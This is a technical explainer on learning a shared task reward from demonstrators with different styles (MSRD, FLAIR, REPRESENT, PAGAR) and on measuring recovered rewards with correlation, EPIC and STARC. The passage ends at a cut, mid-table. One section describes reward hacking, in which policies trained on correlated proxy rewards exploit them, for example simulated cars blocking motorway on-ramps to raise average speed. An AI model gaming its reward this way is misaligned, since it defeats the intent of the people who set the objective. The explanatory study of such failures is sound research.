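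The printed penalty is smaller for a wrong split than for the true one. Under the true split, the left-leaner has a bonus of 2 at Left, which adds 1.32 to the penalty per decision. If R0 is instead (1, 0, 1, −4), the left-leaner's strategy-only reward is −2 at Right and zero elsewhere, which adds only 0.18 because the left-leaner rarely goes there. So the explanation of the two leaners with the smallest penalty is that the task is to lean and each of them dislikes one side.

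If a third demonstrator has a bonus of 2 at Centre, the average bonus becomes 2/3 at all three balanced positions. Adding the same amount to each doesn't change their ranking, so the plain average again puts upright ahead of either lean by exactly 1, as R0 does. It makes the penalty for falling too large, placing a fall 4.67 below upright instead of 4, because nobody has a bonus for falling. The average weighted by visits also puts upright first, but by anywhere from about 0.2 to 1, depending on whether the gaps are squared and which constant each person's reward includes.

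Recovering the task reward therefore depends on the strategies' preferences averaging out. With a plain average, the learned R0 is the true one plus the mean of the α_i S_i, and it ranks behaviour correctly if that mean is about the same everywhere. A habit that all the demonstrators share will always end up in R0. Chen and colleagues' pole experiment had 20 strategies, most of which held the pole at different angles, so it was closer to the case with three demonstrators. Their simulated hopper had only two strategies, hopping and crawling, and there is less reason to expect two preferences to cancel.

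Weak preferences do less harm. If each leaner's bonus were 0.5 instead of 2, the printed penalty would give each lean a reward of −0.5, which is too high but still below upright. Upright stays first here as long as the bonus is below 1, which is when each leaner personally prefers upright to leaning. This makes the assumption that experts put the task first concrete. If every expert ranks the important outcomes as the task does, the split can preserve that ranking even with few strategies.

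The calculation is idealised. Real training fits the combined rewards and the split at the same time, and fits neither exactly. A network's outputs at different states also can't be set independently, and a small network may not be able to represent a sharp bonus for one position. The calculation therefore indicates the direction of the error to expect, but not its size on a real robot.

Tasks with many steps add another problem if the rewards are allowed to depend on the action. Each fitted function is then an advantage, which includes shaping based on that strategy's own value function. In a plain average, these shaping terms combine into shaping based on the average value function, which is harmless in the training environment. In an average weighted by visits, the weights vary from state to state, so the combined term is generally no longer shaping and can change which policy is best.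 Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues later wrote both parts of the reward as functions of the state alone. This addresses the shaping under the conditions that Fu and colleagues set out, but it does not determine which state preferences belong to the task.

Outside knowledge can settle that question. Chen's thesis describes earlier work on the reverse problem, called repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which one person performs several tasks and an algorithm infers the preference common to all of them. That work assumes that the reward for each task is already known, so subtracting it leaves only the preference. Chen calls this assumption unrealistic for most applications. A less demanding option would be to collect a few demonstrations from someone known to have no strong style and use the combined reward inferred from them directly as an estimate of R0.

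### Finding the strategies without labels

Chen's thesis calls the need for labels a clear drawback of MSRD. A person can easily tell hopping from crawling, but would struggle to judge the proportions when a demonstration mixes several strategies.

The obvious way to do without labels is to sort the demonstrations into clusters of similar behaviour and run inverse reinforcement learning on each cluster. A wrong assignment then goes uncorrected, because the clustering is finished before the first reward is learned. Expectation-maximisation (EM) avoids this by alternating between the two jobs. In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that each demonstration came from each strategy:

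P(strategy j | τ) = p_j P(τ | R_j) / Σ_k p_k P(τ | R_k)

Here p_j is the share of demonstrations that follow strategy j, and P(τ | R_j) is the probability of trajectory τ under that strategy's current reward. In the maximisation step, the method refits every reward, weighting each demonstration by these probabilities.

Suppose EM has already found the two leaners' rewards and that both strategies are equally common. A left-leaner chooses Left 7.4 times as often as a right-leaner does, so a person who chooses Left once is a left-leaner with probability 88%. If the same person chooses Left twice, the probability is 98%. EM uses the fact that both choices came from one person, but AIRL discards that information when it trains on pooled steps.

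EM returns one combined reward per strategy, so the task reward R0 must still be separated out afterwards, with the same ambiguity as in MSRD. Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022) note in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* that earlier work of this kind mainly describes states by a set of features, which keeps the calculation tractable. When the number of strategies is unknown, some versions use a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows new clusters as the data require them.

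### Building up strategies one demonstration at a time

Jayanthi and colleagues had two other complaints about MSRD. It needs all the demonstrations before training starts, and it doesn't reuse the policies it has learned when a new person arrives. Their method, Dynamic Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (DMSRD), takes demonstrations one at a time and works out the strategies itself. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues developed it later in 2022 into Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement learning (FLAIR), which handles a new demonstration as follows:

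1. Try to reproduce the demonstration with a mixture of the existing strategies' policies.
2. If the best mixture is close enough, keep its weights and create no new strategy.
3. Otherwise, run AIRL on the new demonstration alone and compare the resulting policy with the mixture.
4. If the new policy is closer, add it as a new strategy, with this demonstration as its "pure" example. If not, keep the mixture.
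5. Update the shared and strategy-only rewards with MSRD's loss and an additional loss, described below.

In table tennis, for example, the first two users might demonstrate a topspin and a slice, each of which becomes a strategy. If a third user's push is close to a mixture of the two, it needs no strategy of its own.

A mixture averages the policies' actions. If strategy j has weight w_j and its policy outputs action a_j, the robot takes the action Σ_j w_j a_j. The pooled policy in the previous section instead averages probabilities, so it follows one strategy or another at each step. Averaging actions makes sense for the angle of a paddle, but it can fail when the options are exclusive. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average drives straight into it. Comparing the mixture with the demonstration gives some protection, since this would rule out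 such a mixture if nobody had demonstrated a collision.

FLAIR finds the weights by random search. On the pole task, it tries up to 2,000 sets of weights, runs the mixture for each, and estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the states in the demonstration and those the mixture visits. This divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. The search stops early if the estimate falls below a threshold. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues tuned this threshold separately for each task, to 1 for the pole, 8 for a two-legged walker and 40 for a lunar lander, so there is no standard value to use for a new task. The estimates are also rough, since several of those reported for the pole are negative and a true KL divergence never is.

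The threshold determines which demonstrations directly influence R0, as well as the number of strategies, because FLAIR applies MSRD's loss only to the pure demonstrations. Suppose that the two leaners come first and someone who keeps the pole upright comes later. The average of a push that holds the pole left and one that holds it right may well hold it upright, so FLAIR could treat the new demonstration as an equal mixture of the two leaning strategies. The upright demonstrator would then have no direct influence on R0, although in the calculation above a third demonstrator of this kind restored the preference for upright.

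Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that early demonstrations can bias the task reward if they cover too narrow a range of strategies. As a precaution, FLAIR starts training the shared reward only once it has three strategies, and DMSRD once it has two. The researchers also suggest training on a representative set of demonstrations before deployment, or using strategies found later to explain earlier demonstrations.

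MSRD and FLAIR both have to run their policies during training, which is unacceptable in areas such as robotic surgery. *DROID* avoids this by learning only from recorded demonstrations, and it uses the variety among them to distil a policy as well as a reward.

### Between-class discrimination

MSRD's loss does not require the strategy-only rewards to differ from one another. DMSRD and FLAIR therefore add a loss called between-class discrimination. Let G_j(τ) be the discounted sum of S_j over trajectory τ, let τ_j* be the pure demonstration of strategy j, and let w_ij be the weight of strategy j in the mixture that explains demonstration i. The loss for strategy j is

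L_BCD = Σ_i ( exp G_j(τ_i) − w_ij exp G_j(τ_j*) )²

In the maximum-entropy model, this loss is zero when strategy j's reward makes demonstration i w_ij times as probable as the pure demonstration of strategy j. For example, a push that is half topspin should be half as probable under the topspin reward as a pure topspin stroke. If demonstration i is a pure example of another strategy, w_ij is zero, and minimizing the loss makes the demonstration's reward under strategy j as low as possible.

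Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues present this relationship as a lemma, but their proof assumes that w_ij equals the ratio of probabilities and only rewrites that ratio using the maximum-entropy formula. They do not show that a weight used to average actions should also be a ratio of trajectory probabilities. A weight of one half requires the total strategy reward to be 0.69 lower than for the pure demonstration, which is only about 0.007 per step for a 1,000-step trajectory with a discount factor of 0.99, whereas a weight of zero requires the total to be infinitely low.

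The loss can also shrink without S_j getting any better at telling demonstrations apart. Subtracting 0.1 from S_j at every step of such a trajectory lowers every total by about 10 and cuts the loss to roughly two billionths of its value, but the differences between demonstrations stay the same. If all the strategies shift together, R0 can offset the change, so the classification loss does not prevent it. MSRD's penalty prevents it by keeping the strategy-only rewards close to zero.

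Jayanthi and colleagues argue that between-class discrimination also improves the task reward, because it forces knowledge common to the strategies out of the strategy-only rewards and into R0. They measured a more accurate task reward than MSRD's in both of their simulated tasks. But the four-position example shows that the loss can also move the wrong things into R0. If the two pure demonstrations are one decision to lean left and one to lean right, then in the true split the left-leaner's strategy-only reward is 0 at Right, which gives a loss of 1. With the faulty R0 of (1, 0, 1, −4), that reward is −2 and the loss is only 0.018. The strategies are easier to tell apart when each strategy-only reward strongly penalizes the other strategy's lean, and a shared reward for leaning allows a larger penalty.

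### Strategies that differ in skill as well

MSRD assumes that every demonstration is at least nearly optimal. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, drop this assumption but keep the sum of R0 and α_i S_i. Their method, REPRESENT, begins with the first three steps of the Noisy-AIRL procedure from the previous section, which give each strategy a curve of performance against noise. It then trains all the reward networks together so that R0 + S_i, summed over a noisy trajectory, matches strategy i's curve.

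Noisy trajectories give the shared reward, R0, a kind of evidence that MSRD lacks. They include bad performances, and if noise ruins every strategy in a similar way, R0 can learn what the failures have in common. The split is still ambiguous, because the curves constrain only the sum of the shared and strategy rewards.

REPRESENT's loss weights the penalty separately from α_i, so an engineer can adjust its strength. Between-class discrimination also has its own weight. Xue and colleagues note that the two terms conflict, since the penalty shrinks the strategy-only rewards and the discrimination term drives them apart, and they tuned the balance by hand. In a test on the simulated hopper, removing the penalty slightly improved the policy trained on R0 but worsened both strategies' policies, so it is not clear that the penalty is what makes the shared reward accurate.

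The discrimination loss is unsuitable for implementation as printed because it leaves out the weight w_ij. Without that weight, the loss is lowest when a strategy's reward gives the same total to its own demonstrations and to those of other strategies. The text describes the opposite aim, giving the other strategies' demonstrations a lower total. For pure demonstrations, FLAIR's formula with a weight of zero matches that description.

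REPRESENT also goes back to requiring strategy labels. It assumes that each person uses one strategy and that it is known who gave each demonstration, which is realistic when a household robot can recognize who is teaching it. FLAIR infers the labels, but Xue and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Training one policy under several rewards

An engineer who needs only a policy, not a way to score other people's performances, can avoid splitting the reward. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) argue that the reward that best fits the demonstrations may not be the one that best captures the task. They instead keep a set of candidate rewards and look for a policy that does well under all of them. An earlier version of their method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), appeared in *PAGAR* (2023).

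The set contains every reward under which the demonstrators come within a chosen distance of the best possible return. PAGAR judges a policy π under a candidate reward r by its regret:

Regret(π, r) = max_π′ U_r(π′) − U_r(π)

U_r is the expected return under reward r. A "protagonist" policy is trained to minimise its largest regret over the set of rewards. An "antagonist" policy stands in for the best policy under each reward. Training alternates between updating these policies and searching for the reward that maximises the gap between their expected returns, as in AIRL.

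In the four-position example, suppose the set consists of the two leaners' combined rewards. The best return under either reward is 1. A policy that always leans left has no regret under the left-leaner's reward but a regret of 2 under the right-leaner's. Always keeping the pole upright has a regret of 1 under both, so its worst-case regret is lower. PAGAR would therefore reject a policy that copies only one of the leaners, without identifying R0.

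But choosing between left and right by a fair coin toss also has a regret of 1 under both rewards. The minimax rule therefore ranks this policy, which never keeps the pole upright, equal to one that always does. The two leaners' rewards share no preference for upright, and neither PAGAR nor a plain average can add one.

Zhou and Li's guarantees likewise depend on the set containing at least one reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. A set that is too small may contain no such reward, and if the set is too large, no policy can do well under all its members. They recommend starting with a small set and adjusting its size based on the results, which requires some way of telling whether the learned policy has done the task.

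## Scoring a recovered reward by its correlation with the true one

MSRD and its successors all return a function labelled R0, but nothing in their losses shows whether it is the task reward. In a simulator, the engineer wrote the true reward, so researchers can compare the two. Those who work on AIRL and strategy usually summarize the comparison with the reward correlation r, such as AIRL's 0.51 on the pole task.

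### The procedure

The calculation has three steps:

1. Collect test trajectories that vary in both quality and style.
2. Add up the learned reward along each trajectory, and do the same for the true reward.
3. Compute Pearson's correlation between the two sets of totals.

If trajectory k has a learned total of xₖ and a true total of yₖ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ (xₖ − x̄)(yₖ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xₖ − x̄)² · Σ (yₖ − ȳ)² )

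An r of 1 means the totals lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The demonstrations make a poor test set because they are all good. Chen and colleagues produced worse trajectories by adding noise to policies for the different strategies. Jayanthi and colleagues trained ten policies with different styles and recorded ten trajectories from each every 100 training iterations, which gave 10,000 trajectories ranging from clumsy to skilled.

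Pearson's r suits rewards because it does not change when someone adds a constant to either set of totals or multiplies it by a positive number. Neither change affects which policy is best, as long as all episodes have the same length. Chen and colleagues ensured this by removing the rules that end an episode early and stopping every episode at 1,000 steps. If a fall ended the episode, an extra point per step would add 1,000 to a full episode but only 50 to one that ended after 50 steps, so r would change.

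Correlation ignores scale, but scale matters in the maximum-entropy model, where doubling every reward makes the demonstrator act less randomly. A learned reward can have a correlation of 1 with the true reward and still make the difference between good and mediocre behaviour far too small.

### Obvious failures raise the correlation

In the four-position example, each position is a complete trajectory. The table compares four learned rewards with the task reward, which is −1, 0, −1 and −4 across the positions, and weights the positions equally. The last learned reward is 0 for every balanced position and −4 for a fall, so it only detects falls.

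| Learned reward | r, all four positions | r, without the fall | Rank correlation, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, equal pool of both leaners | 0.93 | −1 | 0.33 |
| AIRL, left-leaner only | 0.89 | 0 | 0.63 |
| AIRL, pool with a third, task-only demonstrator | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall detector | 0.96 | undefined | 0.82 |

The reward from the equal pool gives 0.43 to either lean and 0 to upright, which reverses the true order of the three successful positions. Its correlation with the true reward is still 0.93, because a fall is so much worse than anything else that it dominates both sums. The left-leaner's reward has a correlation of 0.89 overall and 0 among the successful positions, where its extra reward for one side is unrelated to the task.

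The fall detector has a higher correlation than either of them, 0.96, although it cannot distinguish a perfect performance from a sloppy one. A published r is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what such a crude reward would have scored on the same trajectories.

The correlation depends as much on the share of failures in the test set as on the reward. If the other positions remain equally common, r for the equal pool's reward is 0.93 when 25% of the test decisions are falls, 0.72 at 5%, 0.17 at 1% and −1 with no falls. If the test set consists of the two leaners' decisions, in which falls are rare and leans are common, r is −0.11.

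Rank correlation replaces each total with its rank, so a fall counts only as last place. It drops to 0.33 for the equal pool's reward, which shows the problem more clearly than 0.93. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so a reward that makes a fall only slightly worse than a lean would still have a perfect rank correlation with the task reward. A scatter plot of the totals shows both kinds of error.

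### Single steps or whole episodes

Correlating the rewards of single steps gives more data points, but shaping can badly distort the correlation. Suppose the pole moves from Centre to Left, back to Centre, to Right and back to Centre. The true reward depends on the position at the start of each step, and γ = 1. The shaping has a potential of 1 at Centre and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
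|---|---|---|
| Centre to Left | 0 | −1 |
| Left to Centre | −1 | 0 |
| Centre to Right | 0 | −1 |
| Right to Centre | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The step-level correlation is −1, although the same policies are best under both rewards. The two rewards have equal totals over the episode because it starts and ends in the same position.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, worked out when this cancellation is reliable. Over an episode of T steps, shaping changes the discounted return by

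γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

This is the same for every episode if they all share a starting state and a final state, and a constant does not affect r. In an endless discounted run the first term vanishes, so only the starting state has to be the same. If the starting state varies, shaping can move r almost anywhere. Giving one starting state a huge potential in both rewards pushes r towards 1, because every total then depends mainly on where the episode began. Giving it a huge positive potential in one reward and a huge negative one in the other pushes r towards −1. (The potentials that the paper prints for the first case are equal at both starting states, so they would cancel.)

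The evaluator must also use the same discount factor as the shaping. If the shaping uses a γ below 1 but the evaluator sums rewards without discounting, each intermediate state adds −(1 − γ)Φ to the total. At γ = 0.99 this is only 1% of the potential, but AIRL's potential is a value function, which can be about 100 times as large as the reward for one step, so the added term can be as large as the reward itself.

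### Pooled or within each strategy

An evaluator can compute r over all the trajectories together or separately for each strategy, and the results can differ greatly. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, give an invented dataset of ten people with five measurements each. The correlation is 0.96 within people but 0.13 between the ten people's averages. The two correlations can even have opposite signs, which is called Simpson's paradox. Bakdash and Marusich compute the within-person correlation by fitting parallel lines to the data, one for each person, and the same method would work with strategies in place of people.

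A within-strategy correlation shows whether the reward scores good topspin strokes higher than bad ones, but not whether it scores every topspin stroke too high. Suppose the test set has one success and one fall from each leaner, and the evaluator scores them with the left-leaner's reward.

| Trajectory | True reward | Left-leaner's reward | Left-leaner's reward, rescaled within strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
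| Left-leaner succeeds | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left-leaner falls | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Right-leaner succeeds | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right-leaner falls | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The pooled r is 0.94. Within each strategy r is 1, and it is also 1 over all four trajectories once each strategy's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But the rescaling removes the left-leaner's unfair two-point advantage, which an evaluator of different styles needs to find.

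Chen and colleagues plotted their rewards after rescaling them in this way, and noted that rewards are invariant to shift and scale. That invariance justifies shifting and scaling the reward function as a whole, but not shifting each strategy separately, because R0 is supposed to score all strategies by one standard. Correlations computed from values rescaled this way could overstate how fairly a reward treats different strategies.

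### EPIC removes shaping first

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare rewards step by step without being misled by shaping. EPIC converts each reward into a standard form, then correlates the two standard forms. The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here s, a and s′ are the particular state, action and next state. S, A and S′ are random draws from chosen distributions of states and actions, with S and S′ drawn independently. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term but raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. Likewise, γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential of s′, and the last term removes the remaining potential terms.

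EPIC then turns the correlation ρ between the standard forms into a distance:

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.93 corresponds to a distance of 0.18.

Removing shaping does not solve the problem with falls. For a reward that depends only on the state, the standard form reduces to γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward. If EPIC weights the four positions equally as next states, it therefore gives the same correlation of 0.93 for the equal pool's reward. EPIC is most useful for rewards that also depend on the action or the next state.

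The result still depends on the coverage distribution, the set of steps over which EPIC compares the rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested this in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used, with steps from a random policy, from an expert and from a mixture of the two. They compared rewards learned by several methods, along with a deliberately misleading reward they called Mirage. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows the average return over nine runs, measured under the true reward, for new policies trained on each reward. Higher returns are better.

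| Reward | EPIC distance, random data | Expert data | Mixed data | Return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the random policy's data, Mirage has a distance of 0.017, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.999. But a policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on AIRL's worse reward. The random policy seldom reaches the trap and the expert has no reason to go near it, so the problem shows up only in the mixed data.

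EPIC ranked all the rewards except Mirage in the same order on all three datasets. The correlation between episode returns was less stable. For AIRL's state-only reward, it was 0.40 on the random policy's episodes and 0.88 on the mixed ones, converted from the distances in the paper. A gap that large between two methods tested on different episodes could therefore come from the episodes alone.

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the same maze, close to the best possible. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the steps those policies took, but not on the steps of a policy learning from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, calls this a relearning failure. It doesn't always happen, since Fu and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, trained good policies from scratch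 on AIRL's rewards in similar mazes. But because it can happen, the success of AIRL's own policy is only weak evidence that its reward is good.

EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret. For rewards R_A and R_B on a finite set of states and actions, the regret under R_A of using the best policy for R_B is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of the reward. K must be large enough that neither optimal policy takes any step, at any time, more than K times as often as that step occurs in the coverage distribution. The guarantee holds even if the dynamics change, as long as K still meets this condition. But the bound is loose. If typical rewards are nearly as large as the largest one, it is informative only when KD is below 1/8. Even with K = 1, its smallest possible value, that requires a correlation above 0.97.

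EPIC also has to evaluate rewards on transitions between states that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such transitions because they were absent from its training data. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics when removing shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the available data cover only a few of the possible transitions.

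### STARC and its bounds on regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argued that EPIC's guarantee is flawed because it measures regret against the size of the reward. That size can be huge while the gap between the best and the worst policy is tiny, for instance when most of the reward is shaping. They wanted a distance that limits regret as a share of that gap.

STARC stands for standardised reward comparison, and it is a family of distances. Each removes the differences that cannot affect any ranking of policies, divides the result by its size, and measures how far apart the two rewards then are. One way to do the first step is

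c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

The average is over the next states S′ that action a can lead to, and V is the value function of any fixed policy, such as a random one. Adding γV(S′) − V(s) cancels any shaping. Averaging over S′ removes another ambiguity. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases is equivalent, for any policy, to a reward of 2 at A and 0 at B.

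Skalse and colleagues proved bounds in both directions for finite environments. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for a policy's expected return under the true and learned rewards, and d for the distance between them. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

where U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. Some pair of policies also loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d, for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

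The four-position example is small enough to check. The STARC distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals √((1 − r)/2) when there is only one decision, V comes from a random policy and size is measured with the Euclidean norm. The losses below are fractions of the 4-point difference between always keeping the pole upright and always falling.

| Learned reward | STARC distance | Loss from its best policy | Largest loss it permits |
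|---|---|---|---|
| Pool with a third, task-only demonstrator | 0.13 | 0% | 23% |
| Fall detector | 0.14 | 0% to 25% | 25% |
| Equal pool of both leaners | 0.18 | 25% | 32% |
| Left-leaner only | 0.23 | 25% | 40% |

The largest loss rises with the distance, as the theorem requires. Under the equal pool's reward, always keeping the pole upright scores the same as leaning 90% of the time and falling the other 10%. Someone who trusted that reward could switch from the first policy to the second and lose 1.29 points per decision.

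The first row shows why the worst case can be too strict a test. The reward in that row ranks upright highest, so the best policy under it loses nothing. The 23% comes from policies that are optimal under neither reward, which matter if training stops early but not if it succeeds.

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same measure of size. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 instead of 0 for two equivalent rewards, and 1.71 out of a maximum of 2 for two opposite rewards. The estimates ranked the rewards in the expected order, but their absolute values meant little.

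A recovered reward's score is also easier to interpret when compared with the score of an unrelated reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of rewards are roughly orthogonal, which corresponds to an r of 0. The paper puts the distance between such pairs at about 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, but half the Euclidean distance between two orthogonal rewards of size 1 is 0.71. The baseline for a STARC distance computed with the Euclidean measure is therefore 0.71.

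The engineer also has to choose an environment. STARC uses the dynamics, so a small distance in the training maze does not guarantee a small one after a wall is moved, and the engineer has to recompute it. EPIC does not need the dynamics, but it can give a nonzero distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

### Why a high correlation can still lead to a bad policy

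An evaluator scores existing trajectories, while training a policy on a reward pushes it towards whatever the reward overvalues. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this difference. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward at the step level on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

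The reward learned from the equal pool fits the definition when the base policy is the demonstrator who cares only about the task. On that demonstrator's decisions, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.17 with R0, so it counts as a proxy, though a weak one. Optimising it produces a policy that always leans, and the average task reward falls from −0.46 to −1.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how much a new policy π is guaranteed to gain over the base policy π_b. With R̃ for the proxy, R for the true reward and σ for the standard deviation of each under the base policy, the result is

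( J(π, R) − J(π_b, R) ) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ ( J(π, R̃) − J(π_b, R̃) ) / σ_R̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. For each state and action, divide how often the new policy produces it by how often the base policy does, average these ratios over the new policy's behaviour and subtract 1. The bound applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

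Suppose the base policy picks one of the four positions at random, which earns −1.5 on average, and the new policy leans left or right with equal probability. Then r is 0.93 and χ² is 1. The proxy improves by 0.65 standard deviations, the subtracted term is 0.36, and the bound guarantees a gain of 0.47 points of task reward, compared with an actual gain of 0.5. For the skilled base policy, the subtracted term exceeds the proxy's improvement, so the bound does not guarantee any gain.

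A high correlation can therefore guarantee improvement only over behaviour like that in the test set, and only for policies that stay close to it. Even at r = 0.99, the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.14. If a policy always does something that the base policy did 1% of the time, χ² is 99, and the proxy has to improve by more than 1.4 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any gain in the true reward.

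Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a small grid world. In all five, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, but optimising it without restraint gave a worse result than the base policy. In the traffic simulation the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely. A penalty on χ² for states and actions prevented this and beat the base policy in all four tasks where they tried it; they did not try it on the chatbot. However, they reported results for the best penalty strength in each task, and finding that strength requires the true reward, which an engineer would not normally have.

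*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for average error instead of correlation. A sufficiently small error on the test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward to achieve that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Suppose a learned reward overvalues one shortcut by 10 points and the test data contain that shortcut once in 10,000 steps. The average error is 0.001, but a policy that keeps taking the shortcut incurs the full 10-point error every time. Fluri and colleagues also showed that penalising departures from a reference policy does not remove the problem in general.

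These results matter less to someone who only wants to score people's performances, because people don't train against the score. But the results do matter if people know how the score works and adapt to it.

### Testing whether one correlation is higher than another

A method's r comes from a finite sample of trajectories, so a small lead over another method could be chance. Fisher's test first transforms each correlation:

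z = ½ log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

Near 1 or −1 the sampling distribution of r is lopsided, while z is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent data points. The transformation also stretches the scale near its ends. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises z by 0.35, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises it by only 0.013. To compare two correlations, the test divides the difference between their z values by

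√( 1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3) )

A result beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

Jayanthi and colleagues used this test on their lunar lander task, where the correlation was 0.614 for DMSRD, 0.586 for MSRD and 0.502 for AIRL. They reported test values for DMSRD of 3.09 against MSRD and 11.5 against AIRL. The formula gives both values if n is 10,000, the number of test trajectories.

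But those trajectories came from only ten training runs. Ten trajectories from the same policy at the same point in training show similar behavior, so the learned reward makes largely the same errors on all of them. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* describes the same mistake in laboratory data, where researchers measure 25 samples three times each and treat the results as 75 samples.

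| What counts as one data point | n | DMSRD against AIRL | DMSRD against MSRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trajectory | 10,000 | 11.5 | 3.09 |
| A policy at one stage of training | 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.98 |
| A training run | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The lead over MSRD is no longer significant if each saved stage of a policy counts as one sample, and neither lead is significant if each training run counts as one. The right sample size, n, is probably between 10 and 10,000, because a policy early in training behaves quite differently from the same policy at the end. The correlations might also change if n did, so the lower rows only indicate how much the conclusion depends on assuming independence.

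Fisher's test has another problem here, which works in the opposite direction, though there is no reason to expect the two problems to cancel. The test assumes that the two correlations come from separate samples, but researchers normally score the same trajectories with both learned rewards and compare both with the same true totals. *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) lists ten procedures for such overlapping correlations and provides free software for them. These procedures also use the correlation between the two learned rewards. If both rewards have similar errors on the same trajectories, a given gap between their correlations with the true one is stronger evidence of a difference than Fisher's test indicates.

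A safer method is to resample whole training runs. The evaluator draws ten runs at random with replacement, recomputes both correlations from all their trajectories, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the gap varies. With only ten runs the estimate is rough, but it doesn't count habits repeated within a run as new evidence.

None of these tests accounts for variation between training runs. Adversarial training can produce a different reward each time, and adding test trajectories only measures one of those rewards more precisely. To support a claim that one method is better than another, researchers need to train several rewards separately with each. Jayanthi and colleagues trained each method three times, which is too few to estimate the variation between runs well.

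### A protocol for reporting r

1. Describe the test set: how many training runs, policies, strategies and trajectories it contains, and what share of the trajectories failed.
2. Say whether r compares steps or whole episodes, what discount the sums use, and whether the episodes share a length and a starting state.
3. Report r for all trajectories and for the successful ones alone, next to the r of a reward that only detects failure. Add the rank correlation and a scatter plot.
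4. Report r pooled and within each strategy, without rescaling the strategies separately. Compare the average learned scores of strategies that do the task equally well.
5. If the reward depends on the action or the next state, add an EPIC or STARC distance and name the coverage distribution or the environment.
6. Train a new policy from scratch on the reward, and report its true return beside that of the policy trained with the reward.
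7. Repeat the whole procedure for several separately trained rewards and report each r, with an interval from resampling whole training runs.

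## What the simulations and robot trials found

The research group that introduced MSRD in 2020 tested it again in two 2022 papers. The table lists the reward correlations from all three. AIRL learned a single reward from everyone's demonstrations. MSRD also received a strategy label for each demonstration, while DMSRD and FLAIR inferred the strategies without labels.

| Task and year | Strategies | AIRL | MSRD | DMSRD or FLAIR |
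|---|---|---|---|---|
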